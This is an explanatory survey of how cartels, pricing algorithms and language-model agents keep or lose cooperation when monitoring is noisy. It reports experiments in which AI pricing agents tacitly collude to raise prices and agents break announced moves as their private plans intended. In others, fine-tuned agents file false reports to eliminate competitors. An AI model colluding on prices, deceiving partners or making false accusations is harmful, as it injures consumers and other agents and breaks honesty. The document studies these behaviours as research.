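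People's reactions to noise are less likely to carry over to AI agents. Most people understood without being told that one bad signal was weak evidence, and few played grim trigger when signals were noisy. An agent coded to play grim trigger won't become more lenient when signals turn out to be unreliable. The experiments may therefore make cooperation under noise look easier than it would be for agents bound to a strict rule. Agents that choose their own strategies might or might not be lenient, and we can't tell which from how people behave. Even the effects of communication on people may not extend to mixed pairs, since in *Playing Against the Machine* repeated chat had no detectable effect on cooperation between people and an AI.

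The share of real defectors may be just as important. In the private treatment of Aoyagi and colleagues, a bad signal in the first round was usually true because so many people defected. If only 1% of partners defected and the error rate were still 10%, a bad signal would be true only about 8% of the time. Well-designed software agents might defect at a rate closer to 1%, and a rule that treats bad signals as proof of defection would then do much more harm than it did among students.

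The games were also short and the groups were small. With a continuation probability of 0.9, two honest players under public observation would see about two rounds with a bad signal per game. Agents that interact thousands of times at the same error rate would see hundreds of such rounds, and a tally that tolerates only one or two would not protect them. No group had more than four members in the experiments on noisy group punishment described here. At a 2% error rate, the theoretical difference between collective and targeted punishment is small in a group of that size and becomes decisive only with dozens of agents. An experimenter could test this by giving groups of 4, 20 and 50 the same individual signals and comparing a fine on everyone with a fine on the suspect.

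## Price wars in cartels and among pricing algorithms

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented collective punishment pacts are cartels. A price war hurts every member, so many cartels try to avoid one by collecting better evidence of whether members are cheating. In the early 1990s, the five largest producers of citric acid each reported their monthly sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, so that the cartel could compare each firm's sales with its quota. Price wars matter most when a cartel has no such evidence or doesn't trust it.

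### A railway cartel that kept breaking down

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the American east coast in the 1880s. It could operate openly because the United States had no federal antitrust law until 1890. Each railway set its own rates, and when it lost traffic, it could not be sure whether a rival had secretly undercut it or demand had shifted by chance.

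Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railways switched between cooperation and price wars. Low prices alone don't prove this, because prices could also fall when the ice on the Great Lakes melted and ships competed for the grain. The data cover 328 weeks and include the price of rail transport, the tonnage shipped, the season and whether ice had closed the lakes (documented in Quantargo's *CartelStability*). Porter estimated the demand for transport together with the railways' pricing, and allowed pricing to shift between a cooperative and a competitive level. Porter rejected a simpler model in which changes in demand and costs alone explained the data.

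Porter estimated that, under the same conditions, the railways charged about 66% more in cooperative weeks than in price wars and shipped about a third less grain. In a price war they therefore carried about 50% more grain for 10% less revenue.

Economists studying the cartel also rely on a noisy signal, because the historical record of when it was operating is imperfect. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models*, allowed for errors in that record and still found price wars with significantly lower prices.

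These results show that the railways switched, but not why. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared two theories. In Green and Porter's theory, firms start a price war when bad luck looks like cheating. In Rotemberg and Saloner's, firms can see demand and each other's past prices, and the cartel lowers its price when demand is strong because its members are then most tempted to cheat. Ellison's estimates give some support to Green and Porter's theory. Ellison also examined whether railways had granted secret discounts, which matters because a price war that follows real cheating is not a false alarm.

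Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, also link the cartel's instability to surprises in the market, specifically to errors in traders' expectations, which they reconstructed from grain prices in Chicago and New York. But other explanations don't involve mistaken suspicion. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the cartel also cut its prices as the reopening of the lakes approached and when new firms entered. Both events would have made future cooperation less valuable, so the members had less to lose by cheating.

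Debt may have made the railways less patient. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with express delivery companies, which were all creditors and whose cartel did not break down in the same period. Two cartels are too few to isolate the effect of debt, but the comparison illustrates how a pact can fail because its members need money now, even if their evidence is good.

Written records can help where prices are ambiguous. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein used documents from the bromine cartel of 1885 to 1914 and found that its success depended on many factors the theory emphasises, including the discount rate, the members' information and their ability to reward and punish one another.

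### Three explanations for what algorithms do

Researchers can copy a market of pricing algorithms and rerun it with one change, such as giving the sellers better information about demand, which they can't do with the cartels of the 1880s. These experiments help them separate three explanations that often fit the same prices.

| Explanation | What a rival does after a forced price cut | What should change the outcome |
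|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: the threat of punishment keeps prices high | Punishes it, so that the cut loses money | Hiding price cuts from rivals |
| Failure to learn: the algorithms have not found their best strategies, so prices may be too high or too low | May ignore it or respond badly | More training, or trying more prices |
| Misread signals: the algorithms punish when nobody cheated, so prices collapse | Punishes it, but also punishes innocent events | Showing rivals the true cause of the event |

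More than one explanation can apply to the same market. For example, an algorithm might enforce high prices and still start price wars by mistake.

### Algorithms that learned temporary price wars

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) put Q-learning algorithms into a version of Green and Porter's market. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates of the current and future profit from each action in each situation, and updates one entry after every round. It chooses actions at random at first, then increasingly chooses those with the highest entries. The algorithms are not instructed to collude and can't communicate with each other.

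Two algorithms each chose an output between 70 and 105. The price was a random number, equally likely to be 290 or 310, minus their combined output. They saw only the previous round's price, and δ was 0.95. Each would produce 100 under competition, for an average price of 100, and 75 in a perfect cartel, for an average price of 150.

The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. Across 1,000 sessions, their final profits averaged 76% of the way from the competitive level to the perfect-cartel level. Two firms would earn the same profits if each produced a constant amount of about 87 units, with an average price of about 126.

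To test whether punishment supported these profits, Calzolari and colleagues forced one algorithm to produce more for one round. The other then raised its own output, and both gradually returned to their earlier levels. The punishment was temporary even though the algorithms remembered only the last price and so couldn't count how many rounds a price war had lasted.

The algorithms avoided this by making the punishment depend on how far the price had fallen. Suppose the price falls 20 below normal, and each firm responds by producing 4 units more than usual. If demand is back to normal, the next price is 8 below normal. Each firm then produces 1.6 units more than usual, and the next price is 3.2 below normal. The price war fades as long as each firm raises output by less than half a unit for each unit the price is below normal.

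The algorithms also started price wars after weak demand, when neither firm had cheated. Calzolari and colleagues argue that this is necessary, as it is in Green and Porter's model. In this market, however, false alarms were avoidable. If both firms produce 75, the price can only be 140 or 160. If one firm produces more, the price takes some other value at least half the time, and its rival could start a price war only after seeing such a price. That rule would never punish an honest firm, and at this δ the threat would be more than enough to deter cheating. The algorithms had no information about demand and had to learn by trial and error, so their false alarms partly reflect incomplete learning.

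Calzolari and colleagues varied what the algorithms could observe and whether demand changed, to measure how much poor observation lowers profits. The table gives profits on the same scale, where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel.

| What each algorithm sees | Constant demand | Varying demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% |

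When demand is constant, the algorithms can infer total output from the price, yet they did better when they saw only the price than when they saw outputs, possibly because they had fewer situations to learn about. Varying demand lowered their performance by 4 percentage points when they saw outputs and by 13 when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to imperfect observation. When they let demand vary much more, the effect of imperfect observation roughly doubled. The algorithms also became more tolerant and responded only to quite low prices, much as people did in some experiments.

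Extending the algorithms' memory to three prices reduced their profits to 65%, probably because the larger table was harder to learn. Adding firms reduced profits only slightly, to 73% with three and 67% with four. These groups are too small to test the theory of large groups, and all the firms used the same kind of algorithm.

### When only one algorithm knows why prices changed

An algorithm can see its rival's price correctly and still misjudge the reason for it. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies two Q-learning algorithms that sell the same product and see each other's past prices. Demand is strong or weak at random, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers.

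When both algorithms could observe current demand and δ was 0.96, they most often learned to charge the same price whether demand was strong or weak. After a forced price cut, they charged low prices for several rounds and then abruptly returned to the old price. When δ was 0.76, they most often learned to charge less when demand was strong, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts. Ye then let only one algorithm observe demand. The table gives each algorithm's average profit under the most common pricing pattern.

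| Who sees demand | Profit at δ = 0.76 | Profit at δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.38 | 6.92 |
| Only one | 1.92 | 6.63 |
| Neither | 3.63 | 7.02 |

Profits fell by 43% at the lower δ but by only 4% at the higher one, compared with the case where both algorithms see demand. According to Ye, the informed algorithm lowers its price when demand is strong, and the uninformed one mistakes this for cheating and retaliates. The resulting price war leaves both charging low prices all the time. More patient algorithms avoid this because they keep their prices constant anyway, so there are few price changes to mistake for cheating.

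Profits did not suffer when neither algorithm saw demand, so the problem must arise because only one of them sees it. That supports part of this account, but Ye did not directly test whether the uninformed algorithm misreads price cuts. Even when both algorithms saw demand, cheating at the lower δ was profitable about 55% of the time, so the threat of punishment was already weak. The mismatched pair may instead have failed to learn how to coordinate. An experimenter could check by telling the uninformed algorithm after each round what demand had been. If it then stopped retaliating against price cuts in strong markets, misreading would be the better explanation.

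### Language models and unequal sellers

Language models can reach high prices much sooner than Q-learning algorithms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents based on a DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Each agent's prompt included its costs, its discount factor and a history of prices and profits, but not the demand function. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist controlling both products would charge about $1.92.

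| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two agents that value only the current round | $1.47 | About 0% |

Keppo and colleagues had predicted that inequality would weaken collusion, using a model in which sellers follow grim trigger. If a seller's rival detects cheating with probability ρ, the seller cooperates only if

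δ ≥ g/(g + ρ),

on the payoff scale used here. With g at 0.5, the required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.45 if the rival misses 40% of defections. The model has no false alarms, so it covers only one of the two ways in which noise can undermine a pact.

The drops in price match these predictions, but they don't show that the agents had been deterring each other. Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by whether prices settled at a high level, and did not test how agents responded to forced cheating. In a typical run with unequal data, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices held its own at $1.60, and the other settled at $1.55. Under the paper's demand function, a seller that cared only about the current round would respond to $1.60 with about $1.53. Most of the 7% rise could therefore have come from one agent keeping its price fixed and the other taking advantage of that.

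The results with more sellers are also hard to explain by enforcement alone. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive benchmark, which was more than two agents charged. Four charged 11% above it, and five never settled. Theory generally predicts that each additional seller makes collusion harder.

A check with another model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same overall pattern. Two patient agents raised prices by 57%, compared with 36% when one was impatient and 42% when their data differed. But two agents told to value only the current round charged 29% less than the competitive price, which is too low even for a purely selfish seller. The prompts therefore affected prices in ways unrelated to the threat of punishment.

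### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for punishment. They copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Because both versions use the same random seeds, nearly all of the difference in the rival's behavior comes from the cut. Even a seller that maximizes only current profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable.

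The test detected punishment in sellers already known to punish. Q-learning algorithms responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the seller that made the cut lost money. Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals and paired it with a copy of itself.

| The model trained against | Price when paired with its copy | Response to a 10% price cut |
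|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | About competitive | None |
| A rival that copied its last price | Twice the cost | None, so the cut pays |
| A rival that often undercut it | Twice the cost in seven of nine runs | Matches the cut, which loses money in four of those seven |

Models from the last two kinds of training can charge the same prices and earn the same profits, but only those trained against a rival that cheated punish price cuts. A model trained against a rival that copied its price learned not to cheat, but not how to respond when another model did. Two such models keep prices high only because neither cuts its price. Even in the pairs that did punish cuts, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

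None of the language models learned on its own to wage the price war that would have stopped the cheating rival. The price war would have been profitable, but in each run the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced the model to respond with a price war one time in ten during training, it learned to do so in every run, but in three runs out of four it used the price war only in situations like those where they had forced it. An observer could easily mistake this failure to learn for deliberate leniency.

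Tran and Yu also audited models that received only a prompt. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others chose prices by crude rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should not affect the agents' choices, most of these agents moved to a different point between competitive and monopoly prices. Tran and Yu did not test the DeepSeek model that Keppo and colleagues used, so the agents in that study may still have punished one another.

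Indirect evidence of punishment proved unreliable. Some agents wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so the written reasoning that Keppo and colleagues quote can't establish whether agents punish. Researchers have also inferred punishment when an agent's price follows its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a model told to care only about the current round, which had no reason to deter future price cuts. Their own test uses a single forced price cut, so it could miss a seller that punishes only repeated cheating.

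Tran and Yu also tested agents that had to punish based on a noisy group-wide signal. Two copies of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, traded an asset whose value they knew. Tran and Yu told the models that the two had agreed to order 0.35 units for each unit of value, and that they should order 1.0 in the round after a breach. When the traders could see each other's orders, a forced breach raised the other trader's next order by 0.34 per unit of value. When they saw only the total, which included random orders from other people, the increase was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, and the trader that breached gained from it.

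False alarms explain this result. The traders were to punish whenever the total was more than one standard deviation of the noise above the agreed level. By a rough calculation, that happens in about 13% of rounds in which neither trader cheats, and only about twice as often after the most profitable breach. Punishment also raises the total, which often triggers more punishment. The test shows how often noise sets off such a rule, but not what a well-designed pact would lose, because the agreed orders were too low to make this pact worthwhile even without errors. Traders that followed the rule exactly would spend about a fifth of all rounds punishing each other although neither had cheated. Their combined orders would average 0.96 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70, which is close to the 0.97 that Tran and Yu measured.

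## Programs and language models in repeated games with errors

Tran and Yu's traders punished each other because random orders looked like cheating. Programmers faced a simpler version of this problem in computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod matched 14 programs against one another, and the winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which copies the other player's last move. The rule is much milder than grim trigger, but when two players both use it, they can't recover from an error unless another error happens to restore cooperation.

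### How one error echoes, and two ways to stop it

Suppose agent A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperates | Defects (error) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| B | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep alternating until another error occurs. That error may restore cooperation or make both agents defect. Over a long enough game, each agent cooperates in only half of all rounds, however rare the errors are. In the running example with ℓ at 0.5, this gives each agent an average payoff of 0.5.

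A generous agent sometimes overlooks a defection. If 1% of actions go wrong and both agents overlook one defection in ten, each cooperates in about 92% of rounds in the long run. If they overlook one in three, this rises to 97%. A partner that defects gains 0.5 now and loses 1.5 in the next round only if the other agent retaliates, so patient agents must retaliate at least about a third of the time to deter defection. The rule described earlier for two agents with private signals is also generous, because it responds to only 58% of bad signals.

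By contrast, a contrite agent that knows it defected by mistake doesn't answer its partner's retaliation. In the table, A would cooperate again in round 4, B would see nothing more to punish, and both would be cooperating by round 5. With 1% errors, two contrite agents cooperate about 98% of the time. Contrition is close to the penance that survives renegotiation.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these repairs with a rule called Pavlov, which switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Two Pavlov players also recover quickly from an error. Both defect in the next round, receive low payoffs, and switch back to cooperating. But against a partner that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and is exploited each time. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit for tat highly effective against players that had not adapted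 to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even faster.

The noise they studied consists of errors in carrying out a choice, and contrition corrects only errors of that kind. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection and retaliates, A has made no mistake, so it treats B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, restarting the cycle. Generosity helps with both kinds of error, so it is the safer choice for agents whose sensors or logs are unreliable.

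### Strategies that language models wrote in advance

Language models are trained on this literature and can write such programs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for complete strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into code. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 cooperative, 25 neutral and 25 aggressive strategies. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds in which mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. In the noisy matches, the computer reversed each choice with 10% probability. The table shows what cooperative programs scored per round against each other.

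| Author and prompt | No noise | 10% of actions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told about the game | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, told about the game and asked to criticise its draft | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, given a real-world scenario first | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told about the game | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told about the game and asked to criticise its draft | 2.86 | 2.05 |
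| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a real-world scenario first | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Two programs that always tried to cooperate would still earn only 2.89 with this much noise, and two tit-for-tat programs would earn 2.25. GPT-4o's programs scored between these figures. Two of the three sets of programs from Claude scored below tit for tat, although the prompt had asked for cooperative strategies. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's programs often compared their own running total with the opponent's. Such a program may try to win back points it lost by accident, which would prolong the retaliation, but they did not test this explanation.

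The scenario prompt, which described something like a negotiation over trade protocols, made Claude's programs much more resistant to noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model understood accidental aggression better in a realistic setting. The wording of the request changed how forgiving the code was, but the test without noise did little to reveal this, because the programs that later performed worst with noise looked nearly perfect without it.

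Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs gradually replaced unsuccessful ones. Each population started with equal numbers of each type, so the aggressive type would take over a third of the time by chance. Among Claude's programs, noise raised the aggressive type's share of takeovers from 4% to 15% with the plain prompt and from 16% to 37% with self-criticism. Willis and colleagues propose that noise hides deliberate defection, since a victim can't tell whether a lapse was accidental. Missed defections do the same damage in the theory, because the leniency that protects honest agents can also help a careful cheat escape punishment.

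### What models do after a partner defects

An agent that chooses its moves one at a time has no fixed rule to inspect, so researchers have to watch how it responds. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad round, behaving like grim trigger without being told to. However, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fontana and colleagues that found other early models more forgiving than people.

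In *Playing Against the Machine*, most of the 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and both sides saw each other's moves without error. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat before the first round. The model opened with cooperation, rarely defected first and mostly played tit for tat. When chat was allowed only before the first round, grim trigger described a sizeable share of its play. It also punished for longer than people did after the other player defected. Participants carried out their own threats in only about half the cases where the AI defected.

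GPT-5.2's threats are therefore more believable than a person's, which is an advantage when the evidence is exact. When the evidence is noisy, the model would also impose its longer punishments after some false alarms, unless it became more lenient, as people often do. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because every defection the model saw was real.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though a longer memory ought to help agents put an error in proportion. One defection in 80 rounds is weaker evidence of cheating than one in two. The researchers had copies of seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each model could see from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.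 GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

They argue that an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both then stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds, where it encourages more defection. To test whether the content of the record mattered, they replaced the history with invented cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length, and cooperation recovered substantially. Fine-tuning one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits raised its cooperation with an 80-round history by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Removing written reasoning also often reduced the decline.

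The stray defections in *The Memory Curse* came from the models' own erratic choices, so the error rate is unknown, and most of the models were small by current standards. The result still matters for tolerant triggers, which rely on agents to weigh several signals together. If a long list of incidents leads a model to retaliate, a designer could have an ordinary program count the incidents and show the model only whether the count has reached the limit.

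### Apologies and the end of a punishment

Models can also return to cooperation by exchanging messages. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of copies of one model that a prisoner's dilemma round had just ended with a given outcome. Each copy could then apologise, and it chose its next move after seeing the other's message. The table shows how often each copy cooperated after the first had apologised.

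| Model | After the apologiser alone defected: apologiser / partner | After both defected: apologiser / partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 79% / 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 49% / 50% |

After an alarm, a collective pact leaves its members in mutual defection. In that situation, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time and then nearly always went back to cooperating. This is desirable after a false alarm, but it also suggests that these models would abandon an agreed punishment as soon as they could talk, which would destroy the threat, as theories of renegotiation predict. Ufeoshi and colleagues did not tell the models about any pact and recorded only their next move, so a model that had promised to punish might behave differently.

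When only one copy had defected, its partner was slower to forgive. In a further experiment, an apologising copy could offer to take on some of its partner's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini offered this compensation after defecting alone, but not when Claude and Mistral did. The compensation resembles penance, since the defector loses and the victim gains. However, the models chose when to offer it, and a copy that offered it may have been about to cooperate anyway.

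Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to its behaviour. It apologised even after being exploited, and when it had no further history, both copies then defected in all 30 trials. Such a model could easily satisfy a pact that cancels punishment in return for an apology without changing its behaviour. Compensation, or a round of cooperation, would be a better condition.

### Mediators, contracts and reputations without noise

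Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to sustain cooperation across the same four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and a traveller's dilemma (in which players gain by undercutting each other). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation in which better-performing models gradually displaced the others.

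| Arrangement | Average payoff, all models mixed | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, each partner's record visible | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, and their past partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
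| A contract with payments that depend on actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediator comes closest to a binding collective pact. Each model proposed a plan for it, the group voted, and each player then decided whether to delegate its move to the mediator. A plan might have the mediator cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did. No player can later renegotiate this all-or-nothing rule. The mediator worked well partly because its information about who had delegated was always correct. Tewolde and colleagues describe no observation errors in any of these arrangements.

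Contracts did slightly better than mediators, and they are closer to a targeted sanction because they can fine the player who defected. The gap disappeared once successful models had spread, so it was due more to GPT-4o and Qwen often failing to delegate to a good mediator than to any basic advantage of fines. Both results show that current models can design and accept enforcement when the evidence is exact.

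Reputation was much less effective, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that fuller records can support cooperation just as well in theory. In the reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Clark and colleagues' analysis suggests that adding the partner's earlier partners to the record should help, but the models cooperated less when given that extra information.

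### When some members' actions are reversed

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a noisy group agreement. Groups of up to five copies of one model played a stag hunt, in which hunting stag earns 4 if enough players join in and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 2. The experiment used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and games lasted at most four rounds. In each group, the computer secretly chose some members and reversed every choice they made. It also wrote a plausible justification for each reversed choice, so the other members had no sign that anything was wrong.

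In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the computer reversed one member's choices and 12% of the time when it reversed four. Most of that drop came directly from the reversals, since 78% of hunts with four members reversed would have succeeded if the members' original choices had counted. The models did react to earlier players' reports, but the response was gradual and did not resemble a trigger strategy. When the share of earlier players who reported stag was 20 percentage points lower, the next honest player was about 10 points less likely to choose it.

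The models may have been too patient. In one analysis by Liu and colleagues, honest players earned an average of 1.44 a round when 80% of members were reversed, though hunting hare would have guaranteed them 2. Leniency lowers payoffs when the failures are real and keep happening. The players had only a few rounds to learn this, and nobody had told them that reversals were possible.

The experiment is a limited test of misperception because the reversed choice was also the one that counted. The honest members saw accurately what their partners did, but those actions differed from what the partners intended. To isolate false alarms, the computer would have to alter the report but not the action. The five-member groups also had no matching condition without reversals, so the drop from honest play is unknown. The same members failed every time, which made the evidence against them far stronger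 than it would be under random noise.

### False reports and broken announcements

In most of the theory, false alarms arise by chance, but among language models a member can also raise one on purpose. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Under the simplest mechanism, any report permanently removed its target. Half the agents were copies of a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to reporting.

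In the two commercial settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because anyone who depends on the lake gains when an overfisher leaves. Agents prompted instead to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery that eliminated most of the population within three rounds.

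Ye and Steinhardt then tried stricter ways of handling reports. They scored each method by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing honest agents. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. These are the scores with the fine-tuned agents.

| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
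| Remove the target if a small model confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, but remove the reporter if it does not | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters after one rejected report did worse than chance in the chatbot setting. Honest agents and the model that checks them both sometimes make mistakes, so this rule has the same flaw as grim trigger, on a smaller scale. The last two rules instead use each reporter's record. A reporter with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), which starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/3 after three rejected reports. In the final version, each rejected report counts for more than the one before. If the first three add 3, 6 and 9 to f, reliability falls to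 about 0.10, and the reporter needs 36 confirmed reports instead of six to get back to 2/3.

A collective pact gives a false reporter even more power, because one message can end cooperation for everyone. The reporter would also be worse off, which should deter a member that values the agreement, but not a saboteur or a competitor that loses less than the others.

Agents may still cope with some false reports if they don't have to act on every one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* extends its theorem about permanent punishment from perfect observation to public gossip, using recipients who report truthfully as an example. In the experiments, agents occasionally praised defectors or criticised cooperators. Yet the paper reports that in the long-horizon donation game, gossip raised cooperation from 0% to 100% with DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode and from 0% to 98% with o4-mini. Agents compared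 gossip with their own experience and withdrew help from particular defectors. With most of the models, two attackers who praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than ordinary agents. The agents were probably following a more tolerant rule than a strict grim trigger, which would have ended all giving after one public accusation. The experiments did not control the rate of false gossip, so the results don't show how much of it the agents could withstand.

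The agents also have to agree on what counts as an alarm. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced written gossip with a 1 or a 0 that had no agreed meaning. Shi and colleagues show that models can differ widely in how often they produce even a seemingly obvious signal, a broken promise. In each round, five agents wrote a private plan, made a non-binding announcement of their move and then acted, for ten rounds in each of six games. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10% to 99%. Where agents broke announcements most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

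GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements most often in a game where diners split the bill equally, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. They ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A pact that treated every broken announcement as defection would have punished the Llama agents for cooperating. In groups that mixed models, some agents treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as idle talk, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted all ten rounds.

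Even a 15% rate would ruin such a pact. If five agents each broke 15% of their announcements independently, at least one would do so in 56% of rounds. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the end, so grim trigger would have ended cooperation before they had learned anything. A binding pact might have made them more careful from the start, but a designer who can't be sure of that could begin with a trial period in which alarms have no consequences.

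### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions between AI agents will outnumber those that involve people. Many of those agents are likely to be copies of a few popular models, so it matters whether copies fail together. For example, in the first round of the diners' game reported by Shi and colleagues, every Claude agent in every group broke its announcement, but only 6% did in the next round.

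Copies that move together like this would raise several alarms at once and then none. If all of them really have defected, punishing everyone is the same as punishing the guilty, and the main objection to collective punishment no longer applies. But the group gains little by punishing them, since the copies stopped defecting on their own after seeing the results.

Copies of a model with the same weights can behave differently when they are in different positions. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, two copies of Gemini behaved almost identically after both had defected. When only one had defected, its victim was less than half as likely to cooperate next. The earlier calculation, in which shared errors made collective pacts workable in large groups, therefore applies best to copies that face the same ambiguous instruction at the same moment. Agents with different tasks and histories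 will probably make more of their mistakes separately. An operator can't tell from an average error rate whether agents make mistakes together or separately, and would have to record how often alarms about different agents coincide.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied the error rate for language models under a binding pact that punishes everyone after any alarm. Mengel and colleagues tested something similar with people, but their group total was exact. CoopEval has binding mediators but no noise. The stag hunt does include errors, but its players have no pact.

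An experimenter could combine them in a public goods game with a 99% chance of another round. The game would use the payoffs and individual reports from the earlier group example, in which honest agents get a bad report 2% of the time. Code would carry out one of three punishments: a permanent end to cooperation for all, the mildest collective penalty that deters defection, or a penalty on the suspect alone. If every agent responds to its incentives, the earlier formulas give the following values.

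| Agents | Permanent collective punishment | Mildest collective punishment that deters | Suspect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The games would have to be long. In ten rounds, two honest agents have only a one in three chance of seeing any false alarm, so a permanent punishment would look harmless in most runs. The 500-round games in *The Memory Curse* show that longer tests are practical. The experimenter should also record separately what each agent chose, what the computer carried out and what the others saw. Altering the reports in some runs and the actions in others would show whether models treat a misreading differently from a real but unintended defection.

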